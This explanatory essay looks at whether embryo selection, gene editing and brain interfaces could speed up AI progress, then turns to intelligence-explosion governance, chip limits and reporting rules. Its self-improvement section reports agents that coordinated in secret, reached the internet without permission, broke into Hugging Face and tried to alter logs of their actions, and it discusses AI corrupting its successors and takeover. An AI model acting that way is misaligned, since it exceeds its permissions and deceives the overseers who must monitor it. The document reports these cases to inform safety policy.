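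AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, reads a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a particular tissue. To judge the effect of a change to the DNA, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the change and compare the predictions. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model matched or beat the best rival models on 25 of 26 tests of this kind. By January 2026 more than 3,000 scientists had used it, and it was handling about a million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026).

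Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) extends this with precomputed predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, applied the atlas to the genomes of more than 54,000 people, grouping rare variants by their predicted effects. He found 22% more links between non-coding DNA and traits such as blood protein levels. Another team used the atlas to find a variant that earlier research had overlooked in a gene linked to severe epilepsy, then confirmed the variant's effect by experiment.

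So computers already speed up genetics without any help from genetically enhanced people. But choosing between embryos requires predicting how one person will differ from another, and AlphaGenome is weaker at that. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, compared its predictions with measured gene activity in hundreds of people. For 971 of 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, AlphaGenome tended to predict higher activity for people whose gene was less active. It did better than its predecessor but worse than much simpler statistical models trained on individuals' data.

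Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, suggest a reason: developers usually train such models on a standard reference genome, which leaves out the genetic differences between people. Training on personal genomes may fix this. Even then, predicting a gene's activity would not show how much the gene matters for reasoning or memory. Geneticists learn that by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Faster computers help to analyse the data, but someone still has to recruit and test the volunteers.

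### How well DNA predicts ability

Thousands of genetic variants influence cognitive ability, nearly all of them slightly. Geneticists combine them into a polygenic score, which adds up the variants a person carries, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with the trait in a large sample. They usually measure a score's accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the trait between people that the score accounts for.

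Polygenic scores for cognitive ability have improved a lot. The score used in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) explained 4.3% of the differences in IQ. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) reports 12% by early adulthood, and 15% for the part of ability that stays stable across childhood.

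These percentages come from comparing people in different families, where a score can reflect upbringing as well as biology. Parents provide both genes and a home, and some genetic variants associated with high test results may be markers of a helpful home. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so only the direct effect of the genes helps in choosing between them. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore stresses testing the companies' scores on siblings.

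Some scores do badly on that test. The historian Emily Merchant writes in an article from UC Davis that the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* likewise traces about half of its scores' predictive power to differences between families.

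One commercial score seems to hold up much better. It explains 16.4% of the differences on a 13-question reasoning test, and its makers checked it on 4,642 sibling pairs of European ancestry. Among unrelated people, a score one standard deviation higher went with a test result 0.41 standard deviations higher. Among siblings the figure was 0.36, which rises to 0.46 after correcting for how crudely such a short test measures ability. The company keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score to check this result, though the company found a similar pattern with a score made from public data.

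### What choosing an embryo gains

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a clinic can read the DNA of each from a few cells. Suppose the parents pick the embryo with the highest score. A score with accuracy R² has a standard deviation of 15 × √R² IQ points among unrelated people. Embryos from the same parents vary only half as much, measured by variance, so the standard deviation among them is 15 × √(R²/2). The best of n embryos lies, on average, i(n) standard deviations above the mean of the group, where i(n) is a number from the mathematics of bell curves: 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. This gives

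gain ≈ i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

As an illustration, take ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the differences:

1.54 × 15 × √0.05 ≈ 5 IQ points

With five embryos, the gain is just under 4. The gain grows with the square root of the score's accuracy, so accuracy has to quadruple to double the gain. Adding embryos helps even less. Karavani and colleagues estimate that the gain from 1,000 embryos is only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. Their formula is an approximation, and exact values of i(n) give 2.1 times.

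Published estimates of the gain from choosing among ten embryos range from 3 points to more than 11, nearly all because they assume different values of R². Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made the best-known early estimate in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos and got an average gain of 11.5 points. By the formula, a standard deviation of 7.5 requires a score with an R² of 50%, far higher than that of any existing score. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumes that common variants can explain about a third of the differences and gets a ceiling of 9 points. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a lower estimate from siblings, 14%, and gets a ceiling of 6 points.

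| Estimate | R² assumed | Gain from the best of ten embryos, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% | 9 |
| The Infinitesimal | 14% | 6 |
| Illustration above | 10% | 5 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 3 |

On this scale, the commercial score's result for siblings corresponds to 5.8 points, or 7.4 after correcting for the crude test. The corrected figure is above The Infinitesimal's ceiling and the uncorrected one is just below it, so the two sides may disagree mainly about the test. The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents would be choosing a child's ability rather than its luck on 13 questions. But it depends on an estimate of the test's reliability, and a modest error in that estimate would change the corrected figure by about a point.

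### What lowers the gain in practice

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. Karavani and colleagues take five as typical for one round of IVF. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the same research group, adds that the number falls with the mother's age and that some healthy-looking embryos never lead to a birth. People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which can reduce the variation among their embryos.

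Scores work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the volunteers whose data was used to build them. The commercial score kept about 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American sample was small.

Parents who want a clever child usually also want a healthy one. If they gave equal weight to four unrelated traits, the gain in each would halve. Selecting for one trait can unintentionally select for others. The Carmi Lab mentions that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism.

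The average gain is also a poor guide to any particular child's IQ. Karavani and colleagues work through a generous case in which the score explains 15% of the differences in IQ and parents choose from ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106 instead of 100, but the likely range is 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below 100. They also checked real families with up to 20 grown children. Scores for height are much more accurate than those for IQ, yet the child with the top score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

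The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* warns, however, that people who don't need IVF and use it only to score their embryos lower their chance of having a healthy baby. Clinics do not offer such screening as standard care, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, lists many professional societies that think it isn't ready. Companies sell it anyway, so far mostly to screen for disease risk.

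### Repeated selection and editing

Choosing once from a handful of embryos has a small effect, but it may be possible to repeat the selection several times before a child is born. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the method in its current form, in 2009. Laboratory staff would pick the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and pick again. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the cells to mature.

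If each round added 5 points, five rounds would add 25 in about two and a half years, compared with a century or more for five human generations. That is an upper estimate for a score of this quality, because the score would get less reliable as the embryos came to differ more from the people whose DNA it was built on, and each round would use up some of the genetic variation. Shulman and Bostrom also note that the process needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them.

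The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs entirely in a dish in 2016 and bred healthy pups from them, but this is harder with human cells. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first birth from such cells. The cells must also carry the right chemical marks on their DNA. These marks control gene activity, and the body normally resets them when it makes eggs and sperm. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* treats getting the marks right as a central problem, but judges several methods of repeated selection and editing plausible within two decades.

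Editing could in principle go further than selection because it isn't limited to variants the parents already have. As a toy calculation, suppose that 10,000 variants of equal effect, each with two equally common versions, account for a third of the variance in IQ. Swapping one copy of one variant then changes IQ by about 0.12 points, so a gain of 15 points takes about 120 swaps. The average person would carry 10,000 unfavourable copies, and replacing them all would add some 1,200 points, or 80 standard deviations, in the same range as Hsu's estimate of 100. The calculation holds only if thousands of small effects keep adding up in a brain unlike any that has ever existed.

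Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does. A score can rely on a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with a nearby one that does, whereas editing that variant would achieve nothing. AlphaGenome could help most here, by indicating which of several neighbouring variants affects a gene. But nobody has come close to making 120 safe edits in a human embryo. He Jiankui, who announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, had tried to change one gene, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

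### Whether the loop returns

Five IQ points would make little difference to most people's work, but the effect on research could be larger, because a small shift in the average greatly changes the number of people at the extremes. About 0.135% of people have an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 5 points, the share would be 0.38%, nearly three times as many. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) quotes Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, imagining a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". That ratio would be about right if admission depended only on having an IQ above 145.

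If 1% of the world's parents used selection, for about 1.3 million babies a year, and each baby gained 5 IQ points, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would eventually rise by 1.8%. If people above 145 did all the research that matters, which is a very generous assumption for the genetic loop, research effort would also rise by 1.8%. Effort on computer chips grew by almost 7% a year in the data from Bloom and colleagues, so selection would add about as much effort as three months of ordinary growth. If 10% of parents took part, it would add about as much as two and a half years of growth.

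This would take decades, because children born in 2026 will start research around 2050 and will make up most of the research workforce only in the 2070s. Shulman and Bostrom concluded in 2014 that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years. They added that large effects could build up over several generations. That is true, but it doesn't require a feedback loop, because families that selected in every generation would gain about 5 points each time even if genetics research made no further progress.

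For a loop to exist, the extra ability must make the next gain larger. If 10% of parents use selection, research effort rises by 18%. If R² then rises in proportion, from 10% to 11.8%, the gain from ten embryos goes from 5 points to about 5.4, because it grows with the square root of R². Five points of improvement have caused 0.4 points more, so k, the quantity from the compiler example, is about 0.09. Even if every parent took part, k would be only about 0.7. Both figures overstate the loop's strength, since research in general gets harder much faster than this calculation assumes. With the β of 3.1 that Davidson and colleagues use, 18% more effort would sustain only about 6% more progress.

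The loop also has a low ceiling. If common variants explain a third of the differences in IQ, one round of selection using a perfect score based on them would produce 1.8 times the gain in the illustration, which uses today's score. No geneticist, however able, could improve that score further. Including rare variants would raise the ceiling somewhat.

If repeated selection raised IQ by 25 points, about 9% of the selected children would have an IQ above 145, nearly seventy times the usual share. If 1% of parents used it, the number of such people in the world would rise by two-thirds. On the same assumptions, that equals about seven and a half years of growth in chip research, but it might matter much more in fields where a few exceptional people set the pace. If the first birth from lab-made eggs or sperm came in 2033, children from five rounds of selection could begin research around 2060.

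Few parents may want this. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and rose sharply afterwards.

### Adults

Pearce relies on enhancing adults because it would avoid the wait for edited children to grow up. Gene editing in living people has made progress, but in organs other than the brain. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease in which doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them and put them back. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease, using an editor they had designed for his mutation in about six months. The editor worked in his liver, which readily takes up the fatty particles that carried it.

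The brain is much harder to reach, and editors would have to change many variants in billions of cells. A more basic problem is that many of the variants linked to cognitive ability probably act while the brain is forming, and no one knows how much of the effect would remain if they were changed in adulthood. But an experiment on adults could produce results within months, so a method that worked even slightly could improve far faster than embryo selection.

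Brain-computer interfaces already work in adults, but so far they only restore lost abilities. In 2024 a team in California reported that an implant had turned attempted speech into text with up to 97% accuracy for a man with ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles. He communicated at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation. Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed below the shoulders, uses his implant to move a cursor and play games, which a healthy engineer can already do with a mouse. These devices read signals from the parts of the brain that control movement, and reading them more accurately would not obviously help anyone design a better implant.

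### From genetics to machines directly

Genetics might also improve computers without producing abler people, by showing how brains work or by supplying living tissue that can compute.

Brain research has influenced AI before. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, drew on experiments from around 1960 that recorded how cells in a cat's brain respond to what it sees. Those experiments were physiology, and genetics contributed little to them. A comparable influence is hard to find in the transformer or in most of what has improved language models since. Systems such as AlphaEvolve use the idea of mutation and selection, but that idea is more than a century old and did not come from modern gene sequencing.

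Living tissue is a more direct route. It is attractive because it uses little energy; a human brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its partners reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish got better at the video game Pong within five minutes. The following year, a team at Indiana University connected a small ball of human brain tissue to a computer and used it to tell eight speakers apart by their vowels, with 78% accuracy after training. Genetics and stem-cell research made these experiments possible. But a cheap laptop does better at both tasks, and living tissue needs feeding, dies within months and cannot be copied. The experiments are evidence that neurons can compute outside a body, which was already widely accepted, but not yet that they can compete with chips.

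### What a defender can reply

The calculations above use today's scores, which have improved several-fold since 2019. AI contributed to that improvement, as the makers of the commercial score used a neural network to fill in test results missing from their data. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* says that one of the testing companies is looking to lab-made eggs and sperm to get round the shortage of embryos. A defender can fairly say that sceptics keep measuring the first version of a fast-changing technology.

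The better reply is that AI could speed up biology. It might work out which genetic variants matter and how to make human eggs, and design gene editors that reach the brain. The genetic loop would then no longer depend on the pace of human geneticists.

Even if AI removed every laboratory obstacle tomorrow, children from five rounds of selection would be born around 2030 and start work around 2055, because childhood would take as long as before. Only adult enhancement could avoid that delay, and an AI able to rebuild an adult brain safely could probably already do most research. The abler people would then be a product of the AI loop, which could continue without their help.

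The reply is stronger if AI stalls. AI might become very good at most research but never become able to identify the right questions, or governments might stop its development. Human thinking would then be the bottleneck, as it can be in Benjamin Jones's model, and a few hundred thousand exceptional researchers in 2060 could matter a great deal. They would still have to find a way to raise the next generation's ability by at least as much, and that generation would not start work before the 2080s.

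## What the answer changes about the danger

A company could run a software explosion in data centres it already owns, and outsiders might not notice until it was well under way. An explosion that needed new factories would involve many industries and countries, and anyone could see the factories going up. The type of loop therefore affects who gains power and how long everyone else has to respond.

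### Who gains power

Forethought expects a software explosion to give power to whoever owns the most AI chips and starts with the best algorithms. That would probably be someone in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and leading developers. A large enough explosion could put a single company far ahead of everyone else.

If progress also required better chips, developers would depend on the companies that design and make them. Many of those companies are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments would gain some influence over the pace of progress. An explosion that needed new factories would spread power further, to the owners of mines, construction firms and power stations. Forethought thinks such an explosion would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly and have permissive rules, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and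 might generally give authoritarian countries an advantage over democracies.

Spreading power more widely is not necessarily safer. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. A software explosion makes a decisive lead more likely. A slower industrial explosion gives rivals time to keep up, but it also gives more governments a reason to race.

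In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. That would make it harder for one group to seize power, but more governments would then have to agree before anyone could slow an explosion down.

### How much warning there is

In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. Better software and chip designs are not enough to speed it up, so acceleration has to wait for robots and factories. In the rapid scenario, software becomes at least a million times as efficient within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip research and factory building, so the hardware loops also start fast. The bumpy scenario falls between these two. Software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware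 loops take over later.

In the gradual scenario, a loop spread over many technologies starts slowly and leaves time to respond, which supports the view that it is less dangerous. But Forethought expects even this explosion to eventually reach doubling times of months or less, because industry has so much room to grow. Governments would have to act in the early years, and by then they might depend on the growth they were trying to restrain.

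Time matters because institutions do not speed up when technology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century of normal progress in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

The type of explosion also affects which defences keep up with threats. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, whereas someone has to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person. A software explosion would not directly speed up vaccine factories. An industrial explosion might, but it would also speed up weapons production.

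### Where limits on chips would work

A hardware loop needs new chips for each cycle, so limiting chip production slows it directly. Such limits are fairly practical because advanced chips depend on a few suppliers. ASML, for example, is the only company that makes the EUV lithography machines used to produce them.

A software loop can run on chips that developers already have. In the earlier example with an r of 2, computing power stayed constant, so a freeze on new chips would not delay the explosion. Removing half the existing chips would halve the growth rate and extend the 41 months to 82, but it would not change the threshold.

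Chip limits would work much better if r were below 1, because software could then keep improving at a steady pace only while computing power grew. They would also work if useful experiments had to get bigger along with the largest training runs, but we can't tell from existing data whether this is so. A government that relied on chip limits to stop a software explosion would be depending on numbers that nobody has measured well.

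Governments could instead control how companies use their existing chips. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that do automated AI research, including ways to pause particular jobs without shutting down the whole site. To do that, inspectors would need to tell AI research from other computing.

A loop that runs through many technologies has no single point of control. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can become explosive even if AI is kept out of either software research or hardware research, so a ban in one field would leave other routes open. Chips come closest to a single point of control, since AI in every field runs on them, but limiting them for the whole economy would have far more opponents than limiting a few laboratories.

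### Why self-improvement is risky, and what to report

Ord gives several reasons why AI that helps build its successors might be extremely dangerous, even if it causes no explosion. It would probably speed up the growth of AI's abilities more than it would speed up safety research, careful decisions within companies, or society's understanding. Larger jumps between models would also take away the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful models. And a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.

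The danger of corruption seems greatest in the software loop, where each AI can work directly on its successor's code and training data. An AI that designs chips has less direct influence over the goals of the AI that will run on them.

Companies already have trouble containing their models. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

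Ord suggests that laws or company policies might limit how much AI's abilities can rise in a month, require pauses when AI reaches certain levels, or ban some methods of self-improvement. He also proposes requiring the leading laboratories to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks that a program can check. If cycle times fell, regulators would know that the loop could soon run faster, which they might not learn from benchmark scores. But a short cycle is not dangerous if AI improves little in each one, so regulators would also need to know the size of each improvement.

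Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, ask for much broader reporting. They want governments to consider requiring companies to disclose:

- how much of their research AI does, and how fast their algorithms are improving
- how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers
- whether computing power, data, long training runs or tasks that AI can't do are holding back progress
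- how they supervise AI within the company, and what has gone wrong

The second and third items would help economists estimate r and find out whether computing power is a bottleneck. The paper also suggests having outsiders test models before a company uses them internally, or placing inspectors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants.

Its other proposals would prepare governments to act. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, develop ways to verify international agreements, and require companies to test some research systems on networks cut off from the internet. They could also run war games, write emergency plans and fund medical defences. Chan and colleagues recognise that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

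Most of these measures focus on AI developers, which makes sense if software drives the explosion. They would give much less warning of a chip technology loop, because many of the first signs would appear at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

### What companies and governments have adopted

Companies have adopted some of this voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much research their AI does. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months. Anthropic also let METR study its progress, but had METR remove the analysis of bottlenecks, which is among the information Chan and colleagues want governments to have.

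OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes these will eventually become safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence used in industries such as aviation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order and a review before staff can use a new model. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after one gained limited access to the internet. These steps make the software loop easier to interrupt but don't limit how fast it may run.

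Governments have required less. In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States had no broad legal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in 2025, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in implementing it to affect policy around the world. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the European Union, either don't adequately cover AI research within companies or don't specify which measurements to report.

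Other measures are still proposals. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to make companies disclose how AI helps them develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to act on automated AI research. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. No government or laboratory appears to have adopted Ord's proposal on cycle times.

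### Making people abler first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that smarter people would be safer than smarter machines. They want to shut down the development of superhuman AI, and think human enhancement is the most promising of several things to invest in afterwards. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, while an AI trained to sound human could have very different motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice their own blind spots and work out how to make AI safe on the first try.

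Sharing human emotions is an advantage, but people who share them can still be dangerous. Tyrants have had ordinary human brains, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by a writer who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gives further arguments that HIA would reduce the risk from AI. Building a harmful AI takes less understanding than building a good one, so extra brainpower should help safety more. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would also have less reason to take risks with AI. Hardly anyone thinks making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were the safest.

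*HIA and X-risk part 2* considers reasons why enhancing human intelligence might do harm. Today's laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, and could weaken if people suddenly changed. Enhanced people might also speed up AI more than AI safety. AI researchers can try many ideas at once and quickly see what works, whereas many safety problems may not appear until a dangerous AI exists. Safety may also depend more on patience and judgement, which are harder to measure than IQ and so harder to increase. One commenter observed that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI.

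The more common objection is that more capable people would come too late. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a defender of genetic enhancement concedes that it will be almost useless if AI able to take over the world arrives within 15 years. Enhancing adults might not be much quicker, since each experiment could take months or years and nobody has a method that clearly works.

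The defender replies with a calculation that assumes such an AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year and that enhanced people would eventually find a way to prevent disaster. The chance of getting through 40 years without that AI is 0.95^40, or 12.9%, compared with 7.7% for 50 years. Having the solution ready in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore cut the risk by about 5 percentage points. The benefit would be about 1 point if the annual chance were 10%, and only about a hundredth of a point if it were 20%. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people succeed and do not make the dangerous AI arrive sooner, which is the point in dispute.

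*New cause area*, a 2026 post in favour of human enhancement, accepts that a pause in AI development has to come first, and treats more capable people as the long-term solution. The pause would have to last for decades, and how well it held would depend partly on the type of feedback loop. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, governments can detect a large data centre by its chips, energy use and heat, but people can look for new approaches to AI with ordinary computers and conversation. Enhanced people would probably speed up that search the most, because it depends most on difficult ideas.

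The case for enhancement is weaker still if people and machines improve together. *Biological superintelligence* claims that enhanced humans, or software closely modelled on human brains, would avoid the problem of giving AI the right goals, but only if they came before other superhuman AI. In a shared loop, better computers would help both geneticists and AI developers, but a developer could train dozens of new models while one enhanced child grew up.
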